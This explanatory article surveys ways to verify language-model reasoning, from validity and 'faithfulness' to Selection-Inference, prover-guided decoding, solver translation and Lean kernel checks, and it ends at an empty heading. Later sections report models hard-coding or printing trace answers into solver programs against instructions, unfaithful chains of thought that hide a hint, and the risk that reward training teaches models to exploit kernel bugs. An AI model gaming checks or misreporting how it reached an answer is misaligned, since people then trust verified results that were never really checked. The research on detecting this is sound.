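# How to verify that a language model's reasoning is valid

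## What it means for a model's reasoning to be valid

Verifying a language model's reasoning means establishing that the conclusion of an argument it has written follows from the premises. Language models now write mathematical proofs, legal analyses and medical assessments that look like careful deduction but may contain a step that does not follow, and few readers have the time or expertise to check every line. Researchers disagree about what these readers should rely on. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argued in 2022 for either building a trustworthy reasoning procedure around the model or finding one inside it. Others would check only the finished argument.

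### How a model writes an argument

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, reserves the strict sense of the term for a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A language model is a function that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", for which the function might assign the highest probability to "be". To generate text, a loop picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A chatbot also has an outer loop that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Developers obtain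 the function by training a neural network, first to predict the next token across a huge body of text and then, in post-training, on sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

People use "language model" to mean both the function and the whole application around it. An engineer may be able to guarantee something about the application but nothing about the function.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Users first got models to write these steps by putting worked examples in the prompt or asking them to think step by step, and developers now train many models to do it unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides,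 that it still needs the hypotenuse, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Each line becomes part of the input the model uses to predict the next one. According to Millière and Buckner, this lets models solve multi-step problems that they can't solve in a single pass through the network.

### Validity, truth and sound arguments

An argument, or a single step in one, is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. A valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The premises and conclusion are all false, but the argument is valid. A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

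Invalid arguments can have true conclusions. For example, suppose someone argued during John Paul II's reign that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true, but the first two do not guarantee the third. An argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion: all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. Anyone who grades a model only on its final answers will give full marks to invalid arguments like the one about the pope.

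Shanahan gives an example with nonsense words: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. We can see that this argument is valid without knowing what a squirgle is. Logicians usually hold that validity depends on an argument's form, the pattern left after replacing its subject matter with placeholders.

Ordinary arguments often leave premises unstated. The surface form of "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" is not valid in general, even though the argument seems conclusive. Some logicians repair it by adding the premise that all bachelors are unmarried. Any checker has to decide which unstated premises to grant. Plenty of good reasoning does not aim at validity at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the standard example of inferring that Smoothy the swan is white because every swan observed so far was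 white. The premises may make the conclusion reasonable, but Smoothy could still be black.

### Formal languages, proof checkers and solvers

Ordinary sentences often hide their form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that the royal couple are paying a call on somebody or that they are themselves the guests, and different conclusions follow. Logicians therefore use formal languages, in which the grammar of a statement displays its logical form and fixed rules settle which steps are allowed. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, start from an English sentence about three real numbers: if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. In formal notation it becomes

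$$a, b, c : \mathbb{R},\quad a > b,\quad b > c \;\vdash\; a > c$$

Premises go to the left of the ⊢ sign and the conclusion goes to the right. Autoformalisation means automatically translating an argument into formal notation like this, usually with a language model.

Logicians explain validity in two ways. In the first, an argument is valid if a proof leads from its premises to its conclusion. In the second, it is valid if it has no counterexample, which would be a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. There are separate kinds of software for proofs and for counterexamples.

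A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step obeys fixed rules. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, a small component called the kernel does only this. Other parts of Lean help people and programs find proofs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in those parts cannot get a bad proof accepted. A checker can only check a proof it is given, so a rejection shows a fault in that proof, and the statement may still be true.

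Z3, a widely used solver, searches for an assignment of values that makes every formula in a set true, or establishes that there is none. To test an argument, one gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. For example, no assignment satisfies a > b, b > c and "not a > c", so the argument from the first two formulas to a > c is valid. If the conclusion is instead c > a, the values a = 3, b = 2, c = 1 are a counterexample, because they make both premises true and the conclusion false. *Basic Commands*, a page from a guide to Z3, explains that the solver can also return "unknown".

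Proof checkers and solvers work on formulas, and they don't check whether a formula matches the English sentence it is meant to express. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean's kernel checks only the proof.

### Argument, procedure, computation

People who ask whether a model's reasoning is valid may be asking about the written argument, the procedure around the model, or the computation inside it. The procedure is a program that calls the model, perhaps many times, and controls what text goes into each call and what happens to the output. Selection-Inference, a system that Shanahan helped to design, is one example. The computation is the arithmetic that the network performs to produce each token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm that arithmetic implements, often one circuit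 (a small part of the network with a particular job) at a time.

One of these objects can be valid when another is not. Barez and colleagues describe a variant of the triangle problem in which the model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides without comment and gets the correct answer, 30. The written argument is invalid, and the 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out. A model could also reproduce from memory a flawless proof that was in its training data. The argument would be valid, though the model may have inferred nothing. Even a well-designed procedure will pass along a bad step if one of its calls to the model returns one.

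### Three meanings of "faithful"

Much of the literature discusses these matters under the word "faithful", which has at least three meanings that bear on validity.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, apply validity to a reasoning process. They define a reasoning step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the statement inferred from them. A trace consists of a context C, which contains the statements given at the start, and a sequence of steps. The trace is *connected* if every selected statement either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step. It is *valid* if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s. Everything in a valid trace therefore follows from C. A process is faithful to logic if its causal steps have the structure of a valid trace, with each inference computed only from its selected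 statements. Creswell and Shanahan can enforce connectedness by design, but their promise of valid traces assumes that each inference is correct, which they cannot guarantee.

Cornish and colleagues call a translation faithful if the formal statement has the same logical meaning as the original sentence. If a sentence about a, b and c wrongly concludes that c > a, a faithful translation has to be a false formal statement, because correcting the error would defeat the purpose of checking.

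Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly reports what determined the model's answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a triangle's perimeter and includes the wrong hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The chain is unfaithful because it presents 32 as the result of a calculation when it came from the hint. Faithfulness differs from validity, since a model might accurately report an invalid inference, or write a valid derivation for an answer it reached another way.

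Some authors conflate these meanings. Barez and colleagues list "soundness", meaning conformity to standards of correct reasoning, among four properties that are jointly necessary for a faithful chain. In the same passage, they acknowledge that soundness is not a strict requirement, since the model can reason incorrectly. If it were, a chain that accurately reported the model's faulty reasoning would count as unfaithful.

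*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets two rival definitions side by side. Take a problem e₁ whose correct solution runs through a middle line e₂ to a final line e₃. On one definition the model is faithful if the lines it writes match e₂ and e₃. That tests the written argument, and it cannot tell step-by-step reasoning from a story composed afterwards. The other definition turns on an intervention: put a different middle line into the text and see what the model writes next. If it works stepwise, its last line depends only on the middle line now in front of it, so that

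$$\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2)$$

for every combination of e₁ and e₂, where f₂ is the correct rule for the last step and f̂₂ is what the model computes. A model that skips the step goes on answering from e₁, whatever the middle line contains. This definition also requires the model to get the first step right, so correctness comes in again.

Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), found that different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also records an older usage, in which a generated text is faithful if the input supports it. A figure for "faithfulness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these properties the researchers measured.

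### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan made the argument in a paper that circulated in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2024. Its main subject is the use of words such as "knows" and "believes" for language models, and Shanahan treats "reasons" as a harder case. One might deny that a model has beliefs because it has no contact with the world its sentences describe. That objection does not work against deduction, as Gilfred the squirgle shows, so doubts about a model's reasoning need another basis. Shanahan's runs roughly as follows:

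1. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by logical rules, because its output is faithful to logic: the causal structure of the computation mirrors a series of truth-preserving inferences.
2. A model that produces arguments in response to a prompt gives no such guarantee.
3. So to trust a model's arguments fully, we must either embed the model in an algorithm that has the right causal structure, or reverse-engineer the model and discover a mechanism with that structure inside it.

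The claim about prompted models is based on how they produce their output. On Shanahan's account, a model given the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" has not been instructed to deduce anything. It estimates which words are likely to come next in human text, and "Socrates is mortal" is a likely continuation. For longer problems, a prompt with worked examples leads the model to continue the pattern, including the intermediate steps. Shanahan grants that the resulting arguments are often valid, but pattern completion does not ensure that each line is true whenever the lines before it are. Shanahan also allows that larger models might one day match a theorem prover's performance, and asks whether we could trust them then. A lower error rate would therefore not by itself answer the objection, which is about the grounds for trust.

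Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. This is the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. Post-training optimises the model for other things, and a training objective does not fully describe the resulting system. Some of Shanahan's sentences can be read as making this mistake, but in the 2024 note Shanahan rejected that reading and regretted having written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, where "cast as" would have been better. Shanahan's argument does not seem to rely on the fallacy anyway. It relies only on the weaker claim that nobody has shown that a prompted model works internally like a prover, and the option of reverse engineering presupposes that somebody might.

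Shanahan's conclusion is more guarded than the either/or suggests. Embedding is "one way" to build a trustworthy system, while reverse engineering is the only way to trust *fully* the arguments of a "pure" model, one that reasons through prompting alone. The conclusion still depends on an unstated premise, that trust in an argument must come from the process that produced it. The theorem prover example supports the idea that a good process is enough for trust, but it doesn't settle whether a good process is necessary.

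People who would check the finished argument think the process that produced it doesn't need to be faithful to logic. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that nobody has to trust a complex AI system that writes software or mathematics if a kernel small enough to audit in full checks every step of the proof. It then doesn't matter whether the model deduced the proof, guessed it or copied it. A defender of Shanahan can reply that a checker gives grounds for trusting only arguments that somebody has formalized accurately, whereas a process known to be faithful to logic would also give grounds for trusting arguments that nobody had checked.

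## Building a valid inference procedure around the model

Embedding a language model in a larger procedure is appealing because nobody has to understand the model. An engineer who controls what text goes into each call also controls what the output can depend on, and can arrange the calls in the pattern of a proof. Models also seem better suited to making single steps than to arguing at length. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, ran DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 tasks that involve logic and found them good at single inferences but poor at chaining them. Even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), averaged only 13.6% above chance on 38 multiple-choice tasks. If a model can make one inference at a time, an ordinary program can link the inferences into a chain.

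### The selection and inference loop

The program splits each step of reasoning in two. A selection module picks statements from the context, and an inference module writes something that follows from them. The program adds the new statement to the context and repeats. If q is the question and $C_k$ is the context at step k, then

$$s_k = \mathrm{Select}(q, C_k), \qquad i_k = \mathrm{Infer}(s_k), \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{i_k\}$$

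The second equation leaves out the question, q, because a model that receives it can guess the answer and write an inference to match. The inference module therefore receives only the selected statements.

Selection needs a restriction too. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts. In a second version of the system, Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to refer to statements by label, such as "sent 3". Ordinary code replaces the labels with the corresponding sentences and discards anything else the model wrote. This version also has a halter, a model that takes each new inference and either answers the question or returns "Unknown". If it returns "Unknown", the loop continues, up to a fixed number of steps.

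One of their published runs is on a puzzle from ProofWriter, a dataset of artificial logic problems. The context has 20 sentences, and the question is whether they imply that the cow is not green. Five of the sentences matter, slightly reworded here:

- Anyone who is cold sees the cow.
- Anyone who sees the cow needs the dog.
- If anyone needs both the cow and the dog, the cow is green.
- The squirrel is cold.
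- The squirrel needs the cow.

The run goes like this:

1. The selection module names the rule about being cold and the fact that the squirrel is cold. The inference module, given just those two sentences, writes that the squirrel sees the cow. This doesn't settle the question, so the loop continues.
2. The selection module names the same rule and another fact, that the bald eagle is cold. The inference is that the bald eagle sees the cow, which is valid but useless.
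3. From "the squirrel sees the cow", which is now part of the context, and the rule about needing the dog, the inference module concludes that the squirrel needs the dog.
4. The squirrel needs the cow and the dog, so the cow is green. The halter answers "False".

A different selection at any step would have led to a different trace, so the program explores several traces at once. Another model, the value function, estimates the probability that the newest step is "correct", which here means valid and on the shortest known proof. In a method called beam search, the program generates candidate steps, keeps the few with the highest estimates, extends each of those in several ways and prunes again. The estimates can be wrong, since the run above was among the ten with the highest values despite its detour about the eagle.

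Creswell and Shanahan used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, for every module. In 2022 the system answered 88.1% of ProofWriter questions correctly and 78.1% of those in EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions. On ProofWriter problems that need five steps, it got only 63.4% right, even though the inference module was 99.9% accurate when given the right statements, so most of the failures must have come from selecting the wrong statements. Accuracy on ProofWriter was nearly perfect once Creswell and Shanahan excluded the "Unknown" cases, so the system usually failed by answering "Unknown" rather than by giving a false answer.

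The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by swapping in the context from an unrelated problem. A model trained to write a proof and then an answer still got 30% of the science questions right, compared with 9.4% for Selection-Inference. The proof-writing model was evidently getting many of its answers from somewhere other than the context.

Separating selection from inference did not always improve accuracy. On the harder version of the science questions, a model that wrote proofs without this separation, but with the same kind of halter and search, scored 76.2%, compared with 72.9% for Selection-Inference. But that model made up facts in 40% of the problems, while Selection-Inference made up none. Someone who has to rely on the argument should therefore choose Selection-Inference, despite its lower score.

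### What the loop guarantees

Because the selection module can only name labels, the trace is connected: no step draws on a made-up fact. (In about 1% of the easier science problems a made-up fact got through anyway, probably because the selection module produced malformed output, which a filter could catch.)

Whether each inference is correct still depends on a language model. If the selection module picks two unrelated statements, for example, the inference module may write nonsense. The inferences were almost perfect on ProofWriter, which uses rigid sentences. On the science questions, only 64% of inferences were similar enough to the reference answer by an automatic measure, though that measure probably rejects some good inferences with unusual wording.

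Small error rates compound in long arguments. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, gives an upper bound of $p^k$ on the probability that a proof succeeds, where $p$ is the probability that the model writes each essential element correctly and $k$ is the number of such elements. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step argument is valid throughout about 82% of the time.

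The guarantee also doesn't cover the answer, because the halter that turns the last inference into an answer is another language model. It takes the context as given, but Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that in most real settings nobody supplies a list of statements sufficient to answer the question.

### Letting a prover restrict the inferences

One approach is to prevent the model from writing invalid inferences. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi et al., 2023) does this with a tool called LogicGuide. LogicGuide relies on Peano, a theorem-proving environment that can list every inference available in a single step, whereas most such systems only check proofs they are given.

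The model begins by restating the problem in Peano's language: it declares objects, properties and relations, then writes the premises as axioms and sets a goal. From then on it can open an inference block by writing a special delimiter. Peano computes the statements that follow in one step from the axioms and earlier inferences, and the software that picks the model's next token excludes any token that would lead to something else. In mathematical terms a guide is a function

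$$g : S^* \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

from the sequence of strings written so far under the guide's control to the set of strings allowed next. The model's own probabilities determine which of the allowed strings it writes. So the model still chooses the direction of the argument, as the selection module did, but it no longer has to be trusted to draw the inference.

With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost perfect on PrOntoQA, another artificial logic dataset, and went from about chance to 80% on ProofWriter. A guided model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, usually because it had left out a "not" when writing an axiom. More often, a model used inconsistent names for the same relation, so that nothing followed, or made a series of valid inferences that never reached the goal. When the guided models ran out of available inferences, they declined to answer 78%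 of the time. Unguided models mostly guessed and presented the guess as a conclusion.

The certificate shows only that the steps inside the inference blocks follow from the model's own axioms. It doesn't establish that the axioms match the problem, and it doesn't cover anything the model writes outside the blocks. In one problem, the premises implied that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the certified inference, then wrote outside the blocks that it contradicted Sam being a snake, and stopped. A model may also make a few certified steps and then guess. Poesia and colleagues encountered this when they trained a LLaMA model on its own solutions. Accuracy reached about 80% when they trained on all guided solutions with correct answers, and 86% when they trained only on those with a complete certified proof.

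Later systems use the same idea with other provers. In *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026), the model proposes short proof commands and the proof assistant Isabelle accepts or rejects each one, so the correctness of a finished proof depends only on Isabelle. *PCRLLM* (2025) has a model write its steps as formal inferences from a set of nine rules, though so far only on two-step problems. In *SCOPE*, the model chooses a suitable mathematical tool and a symbolic program does the calculation.

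### Letting a solver do all the inference

The alternative is to take inference away from the model. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) cites Shanahan's complaint that nothing in a language model guarantees faithful reasoning, and so uses the model as a translator. The model turns "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into blue_book > yellow_book, and a deterministic solver does the inference. If the solver returns an error message, the model uses it to revise the translation. Averaged over five datasets, this improved on chain-of-thought prompting by 18.4%. Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

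Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, describe the division of labour more exactly. Solving a problem means parsing it into a formal description, planning a series of steps, and executing the steps. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model does all three. In Faithful CoT, a system that Lyu and colleagues published the same year, the model parses and plans, and an external program only executes the plan. A bad plan therefore still gives a bad answer. SatLM has the model parse and leaves everything else to the solver. If $\hat\Phi$ is the model's translation of the facts, $\hat Q$ its translation of the question and V the set of variables, the solver looks for a value a such that

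$$\forall V.\ (\hat\Phi \Rightarrow \hat Q = a)$$

Suppose the facts are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the question asks for x − 2. The solver finds x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0, which follows from the two equations regardless of what the model might have guessed. On ProofWriter problems of depth five, SatLM scored 99.7%, compared with 80.1% for the same model with chain-of-thought prompting.

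The hats in the formula matter because the proof is about the translation, not the original problem. The solver can detect some bad translations: those where a formula is malformed, the facts contradict each other, or several answers fit. SatLM can then abstain. Catching contradictions is particularly useful because every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. But the solver can't detect a wrong translation if it is well-formed and consistent and only one answer fits.

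*LINC* (2023) has the same structure. The model translates the problem into first-order logic (a formal language with "every" and "some"), and a prover draws the conclusions. Its mistakes differed markedly in type and frequency from those of chain-of-thought prompting. This fits the design, since using a prover removes errors of inference but not errors of translation.

### How these designs have aged

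Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran several of the 2023 methods with five more recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. They compared them with their own Hybrid Reasoning on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, the expert-written FOLIO, and the hard part of ProverQA, where problems take six to nine steps. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
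|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

LINC, which hands a whole problem to a prover, still works well on ProofWriter but no longer beats chain of thought on the two harder datasets. One bad formula can make an entire translation unusable, so Hybrid Reasoning goes back to checking individual steps. The model gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain and writes a proof tree in which each claim cites its supports. A prover then tests whether each claim follows from its supports. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the conclusion, or its negation, from the premises and the claims that passed. This corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

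It raises accuracy effectively but gives up much of the guarantee. If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", Hybrid Reasoning returns it unchanged, even when none of the steps passed. The definition of a passing step also seems too weak, because a claim counts as proved if it follows from its cited supports, even if one of them is an earlier claim that failed. A corrected answer could therefore rest on an unproved claim, which Creswell and Shanahan's definition of a valid trace would rule out.

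Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, address a different loophole. A model that can write premises for a solver can also write the conclusion as a premise, and the solver will then derive it. They therefore forbid the model from asserting as fact anything that the rules are supposed to establish. Given a rule that late notice makes a contract void, the model may write that notice was late but not that the contract is void. The conclusion can then only come from applying a rule, whatever the model writes. Determining whether notice was late still depends on reading the source correctly, and Li and colleagues say that they have not established that their natural-language checkers do so.

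In their experiments, the solver raised accuracy, while the controls were more useful for withholding doubtful answers. On 240 legal reasoning questions, the best method without a solver scored 87.9%, a plain solver 98.8%, and a version with restricted premises and two agreeing translations 97.1%. On a set of questions about contracts, rechecking the premises against the source removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers that DeepSeek's model had given twice, but also removed 51 correct ones. The older translators did very badly on the same contract questions. Logic-LM got none right, and LINC got 16.0% with one model and 0.2% with another, while plain chain of thought got about 80%. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the systems mostly returned no answer.

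*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments about a case, has the user check the translation. The model proposes a formal statement, the user sees its exact form before it takes effect, and a symbolic engine computes the consequences. The check helps only if the user can read the notation.

Other researchers now use the checker during training. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) trains a model to write steps that pair an explanation with a formal statement for Z3, aiming for statements that are both valid and new. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also verifies structured reasoning steps and uses the results in training. This may well produce models that reason better, but unless the checker also runs when people use the model, they are again trusting a model that is usually right, without checking its reasoning.

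Meanwhile, reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have become good at solving problems directly. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) compared solving problems directly with translating them for a solver, using scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles. Translating did worse in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. They also noticed that some models, when asked to write a program to find the answer, worked out the answer first and wrote a program that printed it.

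### When the translator solves the problem first

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The study used 100 problems from each of four datasets: calendar scheduling, meeting planning, logic grid puzzles and a block-stacking task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote reasoning traces followed by programs, either in plain Python or in a language that leaves the search to a solver or planner. The prompt told the models not to solve the problem in the trace. This gave 2,000 traces with their programs. Another language model labelled them paragraph by paragraph, and its labels matched a human's blind labels on 94% of a sample of paragraphs.

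In the paper's toy example, Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Representing each person's chair as a number is translation. Trying Ann in chair 1 and seeing what is left for the others is solver-like behaviour, because it assigns or rules out values that the solver is supposed to find.

By this definition, 85% of the traces contained solver-like behaviour, and it took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces these passages included a complete answer. Most of this work was redundant, since the program usually searched for the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, inherited something from the answer in the trace. In terms of the seating problem, a program can do this in several ways:

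- It can print the seating from the trace without computing anything. 47 programs did this, 40 of them by GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python.
- It can fix Ann in chair 1, because the trace put her there, and search only for the other two. 88 programs were of this type.
- It can search properly but in an order that makes the seating from the trace come up first, as 28 programs did.

Programs that print the answer from a reasoning trace, or hard-code part of it, inherit its errors. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it and only 1 of the 13 that hard-coded part of it gave a correct result. Programs that searched independently did better, but they were correct in only 32% of 84 such cases, and 37 gave exactly the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the problem and carried the misreading into both the trace and the program, or the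 labelling may have missed programs that relied on the trace in subtler ways.

All 26 printing programs passed when the trace's answer was correct. A test of outputs alone therefore cannot distinguish them from programs in which a solver did the work. The amount of solver-like behaviour also had no detectable relation to accuracy, so a good score is little evidence of whether the model or a solver did the reasoning.

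This weakens the claim that the solver supplies the guarantee. A solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. If a program prints an answer taken from the trace, the solver has no effect on the answer, and the user has only a chain of thought written as a program. If the program fixes some values in advance, the solver's result is still correct for the narrowed problem but may be wrong for the original one.

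That could be particularly harmful in a test of validity, which counts an argument as valid when the solver finds no counterexample. For example, a > 0 doesn't follow from a > b, because a could be −1 and b could be −2. But if the model had tried b = 1 in its trace and written that into the program, the solver would correctly report that a > b, b = 1 and "not a > 0" cannot all be true, and we would wrongly conclude that the argument was valid. Amonkar and colleagues studied problems where the task is to find a solution, so nobody knows how often this happens when the task is to test an argument. A wrong solution to the problems they studied is at least easy to catch if somebody has an independent list of the constraints to check it against.

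Warning the models against solving the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. It nearly eliminated GPT-OSS's printed answers on meeting planning, but not the programs that hard-coded part of the answer. It worked much better to replace the values in the problem with placeholders such as Person1 and T1 and supply the real values only when the program ran, because the model cannot print an answer that depends on values it has not seen. Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, and accuracy was if anything slightly higher.

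This closely resembles the 2022 precaution of hiding the question from the inference module, and it lets engineers enforce the division of labour instead of just asking the model to respect it. But Amonkar and colleagues tried it with two models on two scheduling datasets, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. In an argument about whether a contract is void, the facts that need hiding may be in the same sentences that the model has to translate.

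## Checking the argument, whatever produced it

Some methods control how a model reasons, for example by hiding the question from an inference module or the values from a translator. These controls would be unnecessary if readers could test the finished argument. It would then not matter, as de Moura argues, whether the model deduced, guessed or copied the argument, because the reader would rely only on the test.

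Checking an answer is usually far easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. The same is true of proofs. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that DeepSeek-Prover, a model that writes formal proofs, solved 60.2% of a set of school, competition and undergraduate problems with a budget of 16 × 6,400 attempts, or about 100,000. Nearly all of those attempts could be nonsense, but the checker rejects the bad ones, so a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

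With a checker, the reader can also find out whether a particular argument is valid, which a good track record can't establish. If 99% of a model's arguments are valid, the reader still doesn't know whether this one is in the other 1%. The checker doesn't have to change as models improve, since the same program can check proofs from a student or from a system that nobody understands. For anyone who expects models to become more capable and less transparent, this may be the best reason to use a checker.

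### How Lean's kernel accepts a proof

Programmers use types to record what kind of thing a value is, such as a number or a piece of text. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, as LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains. Suppose `hpq` is a proof that P implies Q, and `hqr` is a proof that Q implies R. Then this is a proof that P implies R:

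`fun hp => hqr (hpq hp)`

The kernel checks it from the inside out. `hp` stands for any proof of P. `hpq` turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, and `hqr` turns that proof of Q into a proof of R. The whole expression therefore turns any proof of P into a proof of R, which is what "P implies R" means in Lean. If the expression were `hpq (hqr hp)`, the kernel would reject it, because `hqr` needs a proof of Q and `hp` is a proof of P.

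People usually write long proofs with tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved until nothing remains. The tactics build an expression like the one above, which the kernel then checks. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes." A language model can also propose proofs, which the kernel checks in the same way.

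### What is left to trust

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement from particular axioms. The user still has to trust that the statement is the right one, that the axioms are acceptable and that the kernel works.

A dishonest or confused author could prove an easier theorem under the expected name. One defence is for somebody else to write the statement in a separate file, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. A tool called SafeVerify then checks that the submission proves that statement. (Whether the statement means what the English meant is a separate problem.)

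An author could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Rute (2025) therefore proposed, on the Lean community's forum, an official checker that would recheck exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track the axioms they use. Mathematicians ordinarily need only three standard axioms, so anything else is worth checking. A less obvious case is `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its kernel. In a thread started by regehr (2026), a user describes asking OpenAI's Codex for a proof of a standard theorem and getting one that used `native_decide`.

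The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a bug affecting the kernel itself, which Patrick Hulin found that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram (code that Lean runs while it processes a file) could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Ullrich and Wieser (2023) had already discussed the risks of this arrangement. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was unaffected.

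Comparator also failed to catch the next bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed that the kernel would accept 0 = 1 "with no axioms", so auditing the axioms would have found nothing wrong.

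A second kernel written by someone else can catch a bug in the first, though it may have bugs of its own. The independent checker Nanoda lacked the Collatz bug but had a different one, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a case where independence helped more. Several versions of the official kernel accepted a false proof because two different expressions happened to have the same numerical fingerprint. Kernels that derived the relevant rule themselves rejected the proof.

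Software around the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus proof as correct because of a flaw in its low-level code for handling text. In January, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) discussed a different bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which SafeVerify had accepted. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, agreed that comparator was safer.

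An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting a bug, and AI systems evidently can help to find them. The claim that checking a proof requires no trust in its author is therefore too strong if the only safeguard is one kernel. According to Lean's August release notes, some of the bugs affect comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. Still, developers can fix a kernel and run every old proof through it again, while there is no comparable repair for arguments that people accepted because a model seemed reliable.

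### Testing one step

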